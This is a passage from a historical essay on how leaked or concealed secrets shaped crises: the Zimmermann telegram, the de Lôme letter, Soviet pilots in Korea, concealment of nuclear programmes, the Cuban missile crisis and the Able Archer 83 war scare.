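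On 3 March Zimmermann admitted that he had sent the telegram. His admission was against his own interest, so people could believe it without trusting Britain, Wilson or a codebook they would never see. It also meant Wilson's government no longer had to produce evidence. George Sylvester Viereck, a German-American propagandist who had called the telegram "a brazen forgery planted by British agents", abruptly stopped campaigning for Germany. The *New Yorker Staats-Zeitung*, the country's largest German-language newspaper, called Zimmermann's instructions a mistake that made the situation almost hopeless. Gaunt thought that without the admission the telegram would have done Britain "a great deal of harm".

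If Zimmermann had denied that the telegram was genuine, Wilson would have had to leave doubts about it unanswered or reveal how it had been read, which the British would have strongly opposed. A denial might therefore have worked for a few weeks, about as long as it needed to. Instead, Zimmermann defended the offer as a justified precaution and confirmed the text again in a speech to the German parliament on 29 March. The National WWI Museum and Memorial's *Zimmermann Telegram* treats that confirmation as the end of the matter.

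Zimmermann's admission proved that the telegram was real, but Americans could still disagree about what it meant. Senator Oscar Underwood had argued before the admission that the German government had a duty to prepare its envoys for every contingency, and the admission did not refute this.

### Whether the telegram brought the United States into the war

The telegram came out only five weeks before the United States declared war and is often given as a cause, but a great deal else happened in those weeks.

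| Date in 1917 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January | Germany announces unrestricted submarine warfare |
| 3 February | Wilson breaks off diplomatic relations |
| 25 February | A submarine sinks the British liner *Laconia*, and two American women die |
| 26 February | Wilson asks Congress for power to arm merchant ships |
| 1 March | Newspapers print the telegram; the House passes the armed ships bill by 403 to 14 |
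| 3 March | Zimmermann admits sending it |
| 4 March | Congress adjourns after opponents block the bill in the Senate |
| 9 March | Wilson orders the arming of ships on his own authority |
| 12–19 March | Submarines sink four American ships |
| 20 March | Every member of Wilson's cabinet who speaks advises war |
| 2 April | Wilson asks Congress to recognise a state of war |
| 6 April | The United States declares war |

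Several of these steps had nothing to do with the telegram. Wilson had broken off relations before anyone in Washington knew about it. On 22 February, two days before Page's cable arrived, he told Lansing that he would ask for power to arm ships. At that stage he saw armed ships as an alternative to war. German submarines had frightened American ships out of the Atlantic without firing at them, and by mid-February trade with Britain had fallen by 75 per cent.

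The votes on arming ships are mixed evidence of the telegram's effect. The House passed the bill overwhelmingly on the day of publication, after a few hours of debate. Yet 125 members voted that day for an amendment to stop armed ships from carrying munitions to countries at war, which would have gutted the bill. In the Senate, about a dozen members filibustered until the session ended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Zimmermann Telegram* concludes that the leak did not serve Wilson's immediate political objectives. The filibuster is weak evidence of public opinion, however, because a dozen senators could block a bill that most senators supported. They also had quiet help from Republicans who wanted war but did not want to leave Wilson in sole charge of foreign policy.

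There were no scientific polls at the time, so Boghardt tried to measure public opinion by comparing what newspapers wrote before and after 1 March. Of the 21 English-language papers, ten treated the telegram as a hostile act, but nine of those ten had already published strongly anti-German editorials in early February. The *Arizona Republican*, in a state that Germany had offered to Mexico, called the telegram "interesting rather than momentous". Papers that opposed war, such as the *San Francisco Chronicle*, went on opposing it. By the middle of March the story had almost disappeared from the press. American war posters later often used Belgium and the sinking of the *Lusitania*, but almost never the telegram.

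This is the best evidence available on the question, but twenty-one newspapers are a small sample, and an editor who has taken a public position is less likely to change it than a reader who has not. A count of positions would also miss any paper that was already hostile to Germany and became more so. A British propaganda office reported on 7 March that the news seemed to have stirred the part of the country that had cared least about American rights at sea. The office had reason to want this to be true, but it was describing people whose views a survey of editorials is least able to capture.

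Other historians have given the telegram much more weight. Barbara Tuchman, whose 1958 book made the story famous, argued that it woke up people who had been undecided or indifferent, because a threat to American territory was easier to understand than a dispute about neutral shipping. Arthur Link, Wilson's biographer, thought it stunned Americans more than any earlier event of the war, including the sinking of the *Lusitania*. John Milton Cooper wrote that for the first time a large part of the press called for war. Friedrich Katz believed the effect was greatest in the Southwest, where opposition to the war had been strong. Boghardt's newspaper evidence weighs against Katz in particular, since the southwestern papers that denounced the telegram had favoured intervention before it appeared. Tuchman's argument is harder to test, because editorials don't record the views of the people she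 described.

Votes in the House suggest that the telegram did not unite the country. On 1 March, 14 members voted against arming ships, and on 6 April, 50 voted against war. War was a different question and a much bigger step, but 50 members still opposed it after the telegram had been proved genuine and American ships had been sunk. *The Zimmermann Telegram* (2013), a review for the Western Front Association, adds that Wilson's government later created a propaganda office, suppressed pacifist publications and jailed opponents of the war. It would have had less reason to do this if the public had been solidly behind it.

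The telegram probably had its greatest effect on Wilson himself. In December and January he had been trying to negotiate a peace and had let Germany use the American cable for that purpose, but Zimmermann had used it to propose an alliance against the United States. According to Lansing, Wilson exclaimed "Good Lord" several times on hearing how the message had travelled. On 28 February he told a group of peace campaigners that if they knew what he knew, they would not ask him to keep dealing peacefully with the Germans. In Fearon's terms, the telegram made a commitment problem worse. Any settlement over submarines would have depended on a German promise, which Wilson had less reason to trust after learning what German diplomats had been doing while they discussed peace with him.

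Even so, Wilson hesitated for weeks. On 19 March, after the sinking of the American ships, he told Lansing that he still did not consider the attacks a cause for war. He changed his mind only after the cabinet meeting the next day. His address to Congress on 2 April mentions the telegram in one sentence, as "eloquent evidence" that Germany meant to stir up enemies on America's doorstep. The Washington Times quotes Boghardt's conclusion that the United States would certainly have entered the war anyway and that the telegram sped up its entry, "though perhaps only by a few weeks".

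"Certainly" is too strong, since nobody can rerun the events, but the general judgement seems right. Germany would still have been sinking American ships without the telegram, and nearly all of Wilson's cabinet already wanted war. The telegram was a foolish proposal to Mexico, which was in no condition to act on it. Carranza formally turned the offer down on 14 April, according to Keene's *The Zimmermann Telegram*. It is hard to imagine Congress declaring war over the proposal alone, without the submarine attacks.

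### The de Lôme letter and the USS *Maine*

Nineteen years earlier, another stolen document appeared in American newspapers shortly before a war. Cuba was in revolt against Spain, and many Americans wanted their government to intervene. In late 1897 Spain's minister in Washington, Enrique Dupuy de Lôme, wrote a private letter to a Spanish politician visiting Havana. A sympathiser of the Cuban rebels stole the letter, and the rebels' representatives in New York passed it to the press. On 9 February 1898 William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* printed it under a headline calling it the worst insult to the United States in its history.

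De Lôme had described President McKinley as "weak and a bidder for the admiration of the crowd". In a more serious passage that attracted less attention, he suggested opening trade talks "even if only for effect", which implied that Spain might be negotiating in bad faith. As with the telegram, the letter's authenticity was not in dispute for long, because de Lôme admitted writing it. He resigned at once, and Spain apologised within days.

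On 15 February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, killing about 260 men. A naval inquiry in March blamed a mine, although later investigators have thought a fire in a coal bunker more likely. By late April the United States and Spain were at war.

The letter was public for only six days before the explosion, so its separate effect is hard to see. In that time, Spain lost an experienced diplomat, and the letter embarrassed the Spanish government and set off a burst of newspaper outrage. It did not lead McKinley to threaten war, and the apology had largely settled the official dispute. It also did not put the *Maine* in danger, since the ship had been in Havana since January. In his message to Congress on 11 April, asking for authority to intervene, McKinley discussed the *Maine* and the suffering in Cuba at length but did not mention the letter.

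The letter may still have made Americans quicker to believe that Spain had blown up the Maine, since they had just read a Spanish diplomat's contempt for their president. But Hearst's newspapers had been attacking Spain for years, and many of their readers would have blamed Spain anyway. No evidence shows how much of the anger came from the letter and how much from the newspapers. The letter can safely be blamed only for de Lôme's departure and some loss of trust in Spanish promises, at a time when McKinley was still looking for a way to avoid war.

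Spain could limit the damage from the de Lôme letter because it expressed one man's opinion, and Spain could replace him. Germany could not do the same with the telegram, because it stated government policy and Zimmermann defended it. Yet in both disputes, most Americans who cared had chosen a side before the document appeared, and they took it as confirmation of what they already believed. Each document could do most to change the minds of people who still hoped for a settlement, as President Wilson did in 1917.

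## Why governments sometimes keep an adversary's secret

President Wilson published the Zimmermann telegram within a week of receiving it. In 1951 President Truman's government obtained evidence that Soviet pilots were shooting at Americans over Korea. This news might have caused far more anger than the telegram, but Truman's government kept it secret, as did the Soviet Union.

### Knowledge and publicity

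A fact is fully public when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Suppose a warship fires on a neighbouring country's patrol boat at night and misses. If only the two governments know, the neighbour's president can send a private protest and do nothing more. The president can probably do the same if journalists have heard rumours, since nobody is sure what anyone else believes. But if film of the shot is on every news programme, voters know about it, the opposition knows that they know, and allies are waiting to see what the president does. The shot did no more damage than before, but the president would now lose votes at home and credibility abroad by overlooking it.

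Governments can hold off this last stage by refusing to confirm what many people already know. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, calls the distinction between knowledge and acknowledgement crucial. The distinction also has legal consequences. The legal scholar Alexandra Perina has argued that acts a state refuses to admit cannot count as evidence of state practice, which helps to form international law. A leak makes a secret known immediately, but a leader may still be able to ignore it if the proof is poor and neither government will comment.

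### The Soviet pilots in Korea

On 1 November 1950, swept-wing jets surprised United Nations pilots over the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China. The jets' pilots were Russian, as The Washington Times (2003) noted in a review of a history of the air war, but the US Air Force's official history still suggested in 1983 that they were Chinese. The Soviet Union sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly and to operate anti-aircraft guns. Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a set of scholarly reviews, reports that they took part in every major air battle until the spring of 1953. Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 aircraft, though air forces often exaggerate such totals.

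Stalin tried to hide the Soviet pilots fighting in the Korean War. They wore Chinese uniforms, the historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks. Stalin ordered them not to fly behind enemy lines, to avoid capture, and the Soviet authorities buried the dead in a remote cemetery in Port Arthur, according to the veterans' history site Korean War Educator. The pilots also had orders to use only memorised Chinese words on the radio. *Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble, 2019) quotes a veteran who said this worked until the first real fight, when they forgot their Chinese.

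*Russian pilots identified in Korean War* (1951), an item in the CIA's daily report for 30 March, described intercepted radio conversations "in excellent Russian" between aircraft and ground controllers. The exchanges were urgent, unlike those in training. Analysts had suspected for some time that Russian pilots were flying in the war, but they called this the first acceptable evidence.

In July 1952 American intelligence agencies described a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union in *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, an estimate that the State Department later published. They thought Moscow almost certainly believed it could add more aircraft over North Korea and Manchuria without serious risk of a wider war, but doubted it believed the same about sending Soviet crews over UN-held territory. Stalin's orders kept his pilots away from that territory, so the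 two sides seem to have recognised the same limit without negotiating it.

Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, later explained why Washington said nothing about the Soviet pilots. If it had, "the American public would demand retaliation, and we did not want war". His recollection comes second-hand, through Korean War Educator, but it fits what officials said at the time. John Davies, also at the State Department, thought the Kremlin must realise it was playing with "the volatile fire of American democracy". Washington may also have had a less noble motive. American pilots were chasing enemy aircraft across the Yalu into China under a loose reading of their rules, and a public argument about the Soviet pilots would probably have drawn attention to that.

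The secret did get out at the time. An American reporter confirmed the Soviet presence in 1951 and a general admitted it, but both governments denied it and the war did not widen. Perhaps official acknowledgement mattered more than the fact itself, but the episode doesn't rule out that Nitze overestimated how angry Americans would have been.

### Secrecy as a way to limit war

Austin Carson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, built a theory around cases like this in *Secret Wars* (2018). Most scholars had argued that states hide wartime operations from the enemy to gain an advantage, or that leaders hide them from voters who would oppose the war. Neither explains Truman's silence, because the enemy knew about its own pilots and revealing them would have made Americans more willing to fight.

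Carson argues that both governments wanted to keep a small war small. Such a war can grow if hawks at home demand retaliation, or if an adversary misreads how far the other side means to go. Hiding an intervention keeps it from the hawks. It also signals to the adversary, who usually detects it anyway, that the intervener cares enough to fight but not enough to issue an open challenge. Carson borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. Rivals can break the limits of a war backstage, where only the other performers see, while the audience watches a limited war on stage. In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an earlier article on Korea, Carson calls the result "tacit collusion". The two sides need no agreement because each notices that the other is not publicising what it knows.

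Carson tested the theory on interventions in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. In Spain in the 1930s, for instance, Nazi Germany tracked the Soviet Union's covert involvement and adjusted its own to avoid strengthening hawks in Britain and France. The theory was right about both what governments did and why in 12 of 16 interventions. That is a good result, but the test measured whether leaders hid things because they feared escalation, not whether that fear was justified.

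Preble doubts that they were. In 2007 the Bush administration publicised Iran's role in the insurgency in Iraq, which it had been concealing. Americans learned that Iran had helped kill hundreds of their soldiers, if not more, but there was no surge of public support for attacking Iran. Preble thinks elites are often more hawkish than the public. The case is a real problem for the theory, although after four years of war in Iraq, Americans may have been unusually reluctant to start another.

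The reviewers in Goddard's roundtable raised other objections. Jessica Weeks pointed out that a democratic leader who hides a threat risks looking weak or appearing to evade the legislature if the truth comes out. Dictators face less of both risks, so the type of government might explain the secrecy better than fear of escalation does. Carson replied that leaders as different as Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman all kept such secrets. John Schuessler asked why a wider war should be so hard to avoid if every major power dreads it. Schuessler suspects that the theory works only where the stakes are moderate and a great power can accept losing, and would not expect it to apply to a war over Taiwan. Carson answered that leaders fear stumbling into a big war through a series of retaliations, even when nobody wants one. This plausibly explains how wars grow, but it does not address Schuessler's doubt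 about Taiwan.

Stalin's beliefs are uncertain too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* says Stalin probably thought the aircrews could stay secret. If so, he was trying to deceive Truman rather than signal restraint. The American response fits Carson's theory either way.

### How exposing a violation can spread it

Silence can also protect a rule that many states obey. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), describe two ways in which exposing a cheat can weaken the rule, although people usually assume that exposure strengthens it by letting others punish the cheat and reassuring everyone else. First, a state that learns how many others are cheating grows pessimistic and concludes that it would lose little respect by cheating too. Studies of tax compliance have found something similar, with people obeying partly because they underestimate how many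 don't. Second, exposure can make states feel more threatened. A state that discovers its neighbour is building a nuclear weapon may want one for protection, however much it values the rule.

Their model has an enforcer, a possible violator A and an observer B. Chance determines how much A would gain from a weapon, and A decides whether to build one. The enforcer sees what A has done, but B does not. The enforcer also knows how hard it can punish A, and chooses whether to publish what it saw. If it publishes, A either gives up the weapon or accepts the punishment. Then B decides whether to build its own weapon.

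Suppose, using invented numbers, that B gains 4 from having a weapon, another 6 from being able to match A if A has one, and 6 for each state that obeys the rule, including B itself.

| What B believes about A | B obeys | B builds a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A is certainly obeying | 12 | 10 |
| A certainly has a weapon | 6 | 10 |
| A has a weapon with probability r | 12 − 6r | 10 |

B obeys if it knows A is obeying, and builds a weapon if it knows A has one. If the enforcer publishes nothing, B has to guess, and it obeys if r is below one third.

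The enforcer wants as many states as possible to obey, and it slightly prefers publishing evidence to hiding it. It therefore publishes if exposure would make A back down, or if B would obey regardless of what A did. It stays silent only when A will not back down and B would copy A if it knew of A's violation, but not if it merely suspected it.

In the model, only the sense of threat changes B's decision. By assumption, B values its own obedience the same whatever A does (6 in the example), so discovering that A has cheated can't make obedience seem less worthwhile. The argument about pessimism therefore has to rest on what officials wrote.

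### Thirteen nuclear programmes

Carnegie and Carson checked the prediction against thirteen secret nuclear programmes, using declassified documents to establish what American officials expected at the time.

| | Washington expected the state to back down | Washington did not |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others would follow | Algeria, Libya: publicised | Argentina, Brazil: publicised |
| High risk that others would follow | North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq after 1990: publicised | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990: concealed |

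All thirteen cases fit, although several motives could explain the silence about Pakistan. Loyalty to allies doesn't explain the pattern, because neither Iraq nor India was an American ally.

By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Officials feared that Arab states would ask for Soviet nuclear protection or seek weapons of their own, and that more distant states would be less likely to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. That September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapon secret. The *New York Times* reported in July 1970 that Washington assumed Israel had the bomb, but neither government confirmed it. American officials had expected leaks but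 hoped enough doubt would remain to delay other countries' programmes by five to ten years.

These documents are good evidence of why officials kept quiet, but weaker evidence that an announcement would have set off an arms race, since there was no announcement and Iraq and Libya sought nuclear weapons anyway.

In this study, "publicised" also has a broad meaning that includes private warnings to other governments. When the United States found that South Korea was working towards a nuclear bomb in 1975, it threatened to withhold loans and military aid, quietly consulted countries that might supply nuclear technology and let officials brief reporters anonymously. South Korea suspended the programme in 1976. Washington had informed those who could act on the intelligence while avoiding an open confrontation with an ally, which is closer to Carson's backstage than the word "publicised" suggests.

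### Six days in October 1962

Secrecy can also help even if it lasts only a few days. An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. President Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and announced them on television on 22 October. In between, a small group of advisers argued in private while Kennedy acted in public as if nothing had happened. On 18 October he met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and did not mention the photographs.

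Those days changed American policy. On the first day the discussion centred on air strikes, and Kennedy said the United States would certainly take out the missiles. By the weekend he had chosen a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to turn his ships round. In a television interview that December, Kennedy said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act in the first 24 hours.

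Nobody can know what would have happened if a newspaper had printed the photographs on Wednesday 17 October, but Kennedy would have had to respond within hours, while an air strike was still the leading option. He had publicly warned in September against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and congressional elections were three weeks away. Neither he nor his advisers knew that about 40,000 Soviet troops were on the island, with short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

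A leak might also have made a strike less likely, because the plan relied on surprise and Soviet crews who knew about the photographs could have moved or hidden the missiles. Kennedy might then have turned to a blockade or a protest sooner. But Khrushchev would also have been under pressure, and might have announced the missiles himself as a legitimate defence of Cuba, which would have made withdrawing them later humiliating. On balance the leak would probably have made war more likely, because both leaders would have taken public positions before working out what they could accept.

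Senator Kenneth Keating had been saying publicly since 10 October that the Soviet Union was building missile bases in Cuba. The government could dismiss this because Keating offered no proof, but it could not have dismissed its own photographs if they had leaked and appeared on a front page.

The crisis ended with another shared secret. Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Khrushchev kept the promise secret even though he could have embarrassed Kennedy by revealing it.

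### What silence costs

Silence can leave other countries exposed to a danger they don't know about. The United States concealed what it knew of Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s, and the rest of the world learned how far Iraq had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. Habitual concealment also makes silence less reassuring. In the example above, if B were sure that the enforcer published every violation, it could take silence as proof that A was obeying. Once B suspects that the enforcer hides some violations, r rises, and if r passes one third, B builds a weapon even if A is innocent. Carnegie and Carson suggest that such fears may help explain why states gave international nuclear inspectors stronger powers after 1990.

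Such secrecy also harms voters. When Americans elected a new president in November 1952, their government had not told them that their airmen were fighting the Soviet Union. That same month, a navy pilot, Royce Williams, shot down four Soviet fighters in a single fight. The records stayed classified for decades, and CBS News reported that he received the Medal of Honor only in February 2026, at the age of 100. Congress had little say either. Preble quotes a State Department memo advising the government to leave itself free to take limited military action against Soviet forces without a declaration of war.

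Winter-Levy asks how to judge democratic leaders who deceive the public out of a reasonable wish to avoid a wider war. The length of the deception should matter a good deal. Kennedy hid the missiles for six days and then told the country, so voters could judge his decision while it still mattered. Truman's fear of escalation may have justified silence during the fighting, but it is much harder to see how it justified an official history that still pointed to Chinese pilots thirty years after the armistice.

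## Able Archer 83 and whether stolen secrets reassured either side

In the autumn of 1983, the Soviet Union and NATO each held genuine secrets about the other. Neither side published them, so the episode is a useful test of how true information affects a crisis when only officials have it. East German spies had copied NATO's war plans, and Warsaw Pact officers knew the script of NATO's yearly nuclear exercise, Able Archer, before it began. British intelligence had an agent inside the KGB, the Soviet security service, who reported that Moscow feared an American nuclear attack. Historians still disagree about whether these secrets reassured either side.

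### The exercise and the Soviet alert

Able Archer was a command-post exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, but no army moved. In 1983 it ran from 2 to 11 November, at the end of a much larger series of manoeuvres called Autumn Forge. In the script, which Miles recounts in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, the Soviet Union invades Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then sends its army into West Germany on 4 November, using chemical weapons. NATO tries to stop the advance with nuclear strikes on East European cities and, when these fail, launches an all-out attack.

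A British report of March 1984, cited by the National Security Archive (2025), a private research group in Washington that presses for declassification, describes several features that were new in the 1983 exercise. NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years its imaginary forces had started at full alert, but in 1983 a series of messages first took them through each stage of alert. An eavesdropper would have heard something more like the approach of a real war. According to Fischer's internal CIA article, *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations*, the original plan included brief appearances by President Reagan and Vice President Bush, but the White House kept them out to make clear that this was only a rehearsal.

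The exercise came at a bad time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. In October the United States invaded Grenada. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had told a West German politician in January that the missiles could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, according to a record in a National Security Archive collection (2018).

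The fullest account of the Soviet alert is a January 1989 memo by Leonard Perroots, who had been in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe and was about to retire. State Department historians reproduced it in 2021 in an *Editorial Note* to their official record of the period. On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied everywhere, at least 108 aircraft were involved.

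Perroots read about this on 5 November in a report from the National Security Agency. In early December, another agency report showed that the Soviet 4th Air Army, in Poland, had also gone on alert. The alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Viktor Yesin, then an officer in the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces, recalled that some nuclear missile units also went on "combat alert".

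### RYaN, the search for signs of a surprise attack

Soviet spies had been looking for signs of an attack for more than two years. In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its senior officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The project that followed was called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Its designers expected preparations for war to disturb peacetime routine in many small ways, and they hoped a computer could eventually combine the signs.

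Some of the signs were strange. The KGB asked its London station to monitor the prices that blood banks paid donors, although British donors are not paid. A later catalogue listed 292 indicators, including unusually full car parks at the White House and the transfer of historic documents from the US National Archives to hardened shelters.

Fischer traces this method to 1941. Stalin received many accurate warnings of the German invasion, but he distrusted secret sources because he thought an enemy could control any of them. He wanted indirect signs that nobody could fake, so his chief of military intelligence had the idea of watching the price of mutton in occupied Europe. An army preparing for a Russian winter would need sheepskin coats, and slaughtering so many sheep would lower the price. But Hitler expected to win by autumn and ordered no winter coats, so the price gave no warning. The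 men who ran the Soviet Union in 1983 had lived through the invasion, and in RYaN, unlike Stalin, they assumed the worst.

The way RYaN collected information was also flawed, because KGB stations had to report alarming signs even if their own officers did not believe them. These reports alarmed headquarters, which asked for more. Oleg Gordievsky, the British agent in the KGB's London station, called this a vicious circle.

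Historians disagree about how much RYaN mattered in November 1983. Miles considers it an unfinished research project that no leader would have trusted with a decision about war. In October, a month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told his East German allies that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. He also told them that some stations were already reporting every two weeks. So the computer system was years from completion, but spies were already sending reports that could alarm Moscow.

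### What Soviet-bloc spies knew about NATO

The Soviet Union also had much better sources than blood prices. According to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* (2003), agents in the West gave the Stasi, the East German security ministry, the 1981 war plan of an American army corps in Germany and technical details of the Pershing II.

The most relevant agent was Rainer Rupp, who worked at NATO headquarters in Brussels. He has said that his handlers contacted him on 9 November to ask whether NATO was preparing a nuclear attack, and that he told them he saw no preparations. Miles accepts that Rupp reported "no indication that NATO was preparing for war", but historians have been able to confirm only parts of his account. Rupp told much of it decades later, after books and documentaries had made the war scare famous, and he had an obvious interest in appearing as the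 spy who prevented a war.

The surviving files can't settle whether stolen secrets reassured either side. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch destroyed most of its papers in 1990 and kept some as what the Wilson Center calls a "trophy case", so the papers that survive are likely to make the spies look good. Miles dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, the day Rupp says he answered, but no document connects the two.

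Other evidence that the East understood the exercise doesn't depend on Rupp. An East German military report described the exercise's script in detail beforehand and explained that the move to nuclear war served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. The report's title refers to a related exercise, Wintex/Cimex 83, though Miles says the report covers both. The Soviet military could listen to an hourly test signal on the network that NATO would have used to release nuclear weapons. Gelii Batenin, of the Soviet General Staff, said the listeners believed they would recognise a real order.

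### Why true plans did not reassure

The central finding of the Stasi documents, according to the Wilson Center, is that Warsaw Pact leaders knew from their spies that NATO's strategy was defensive. But even among themselves, they acted on the assumption that the strategy could be a cover for a surprise nuclear strike.

Moscow had some reason not to be reassured by the stolen plans, even though nobody there seems to have doubted that they were authentic. A NATO that wanted only to defend itself would have defensive plans and annual exercises, but so would a NATO planning a surprise attack, because changing either would give the attack away. The plans were therefore about equally likely in both cases, a likelihood ratio close to 1.

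The East could also read the same fact in two ways. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a study of Stasi files on RYaN by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes how the KGB and its East German partners learned about NATO's "crisis management" system, which NATO had designed to detect a Warsaw Pact attack in time to mount a defence. The two services simply declared that the system had a dual purpose and could also help NATO attack.

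Soviet leaders may also have expected NATO to behave as they did. Until 1987 the Warsaw Pact's war plans included a breakthrough to the Rhine. In 1968 the Soviet Union had used exercises to cover the movement of troops into Czechoslovakia, so its leaders had reason to wonder whether a NATO exercise might also hide an invasion.

The spies at NATO headquarters also could not rule out the attack that Moscow feared most. An American president might have decided on a nuclear strike in Washington without telling Brussels. Schaefer and colleagues argue that the KGB resorted to counting indirect signs because it had no agent close to such a decision, and an East German report from 1986 acknowledges this gap. Rupp could truthfully have reported that his colleagues were preparing nothing, but a suspicious reader could still have thought that Washington had not told them about a strike.

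The radio signal was better evidence than the plans because an attacker could less easily do without it. NATO could leave a defensive plan in its files while preparing to attack, but it would still have to send an order to its nuclear units. Continued silence on the radio network was therefore some evidence that no attack was coming, at least from weapons that depended on that network.

Even if Soviet leaders had been certain that no attack was coming in November 1983, they would still have feared for the longer term. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, judged that they were not especially worried about an immediate clash but were very nervous about a decisive shift in military power over the next five to ten years. Andropov had said much the same in July 1981, when he told the Stasi chief, Erich Mielke, that the United States was "preparing for war, but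 it is not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough superiority to dictate terms. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and stolen documents could easily make it worse. Accurate details of the Pershing II, for example, would only have confirmed that the balance was moving against the Soviet Union.

### What Gordievsky's warning did in Washington

Gordievsky told his British handlers about RYaN and the anxiety in Moscow. He also described a telegram that the KGB sent to its stations on the night of 8 or 9 November (he could not remember which). It wrongly reported an alert at American bases and offered several explanations, including the recent bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut and the start of a countdown to a surprise nuclear war. Nobody has found a copy of the telegram, and Gordievsky did not include it in the collection of KGB cables he later published.

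Britain passed his reports to Washington but hid his identity, so American analysts could not judge for themselves how reliable he was. Some also suspected that the British were exaggerating. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, wanted Reagan to soften his policy towards Moscow. Fischer confirms that Britain pressed the material on the Americans partly to influence Reagan, so even true reports could look like lobbying.

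The analysts also lacked information about their own side. Since early 1981 American bombers and warships had been probing Soviet borders in operations meant to unsettle the Soviet leadership. Squadrons sometimes flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned away at the last minute. Few officials knew about this programme, and the intelligence agencies had not been told. Soviet fear therefore seemed to have no cause and was easier to dismiss. Two special estimates, in May and August 1984, concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was propaganda.

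The reports did reach Reagan, but accounts of their effect on him conflict. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled in 1988 that he had discussed them with the president several times. According to McFarlane, Reagan thought the Soviets were either "paranoid in strange ways we could not let bother us" or pretending to be afraid to influence American policy. Neither possibility gave him a reason to change course. McFarlane said Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second. McFarlane saw Reagan's conciliatory speech of January 1984 as part of that plan.

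The journalist Don Oberdorfer, whom Fischer quotes, describes the same two men differently. In early 1984 the CIA's director, William Casey, sent the White House a survey of Soviet attitudes based partly on Gordievsky's reports. Reagan seemed unusually grave after reading it and asked McFarlane, "Do you suppose they really believe that?" He could not see how they could, but thought the possibility was worth considering.

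Reagan's diary also counts against McFarlane's version. On 18 November 1983 he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. A diary entry from the time is better evidence than a recollection five years later. But it is unclear whether Gordievsky's reporting on Able Archer prompted the entry. Oberdorfer dates the report of Soviet alarm over the exercise to "a few weeks" after it ended, and Reagan was writing only one week after. He may have been thinking of Gordievsky's earlier reports, or of the many other channels through which Moscow was expressing anxiety.

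In another remark, which the National Security Archive (2013) published, Reagan wondered whether the Soviets were "scared of us" and said he would like to explore this with them face to face. The warning probably strengthened his existing wish to talk. British intelligence smuggled Gordievsky out of the Soviet Union in 1985, and his full account began to circulate in Washington that October, a month before Reagan first met Mikhail Gorbachev. By then both governments had agreed to the meeting.

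### The alert that nobody answered

The most important decision on the Western side was made without Gordievsky's help. <br>

On 5 November Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, about unusual activity in East Germany that was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of real American forces. Perroots advised him to watch and wait, because the evidence did not justify a higher alert. Minter left his forces as they were, and several days later the Soviet units returned to normal.

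Perroots did not yet know about the nuclear preparations in Poland, which were reported to him four weeks later, or that the KGB was searching for signs of an attack. He wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised "if I had known then what I later found out." Two American intelligence officials who commented on his memo also worried that another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert, with serious risk of escalation.

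This suggests that better intelligence does not always make crises safer. A prompt and accurate report that Soviet crews were preparing nuclear weapons might have led Minter to raise his own alert, and Soviet listeners could have taken that as the attack they had been told to expect. Along with the report, he needed an explanation that the Soviet crews were probably afraid. Gordievsky's information might have provided that explanation, but it did not reach the officers who had to decide.

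### How dangerous the episode was

American analysts first concluded, in the estimate of May 1984, that there had been little danger, because Moscow had alerted only selected air units and so could not have expected a NATO attack. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House, disagreed. Its staff had read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials in an inquiry prompted by Perroots's memo. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the board's secret report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after a long struggle to have it released.

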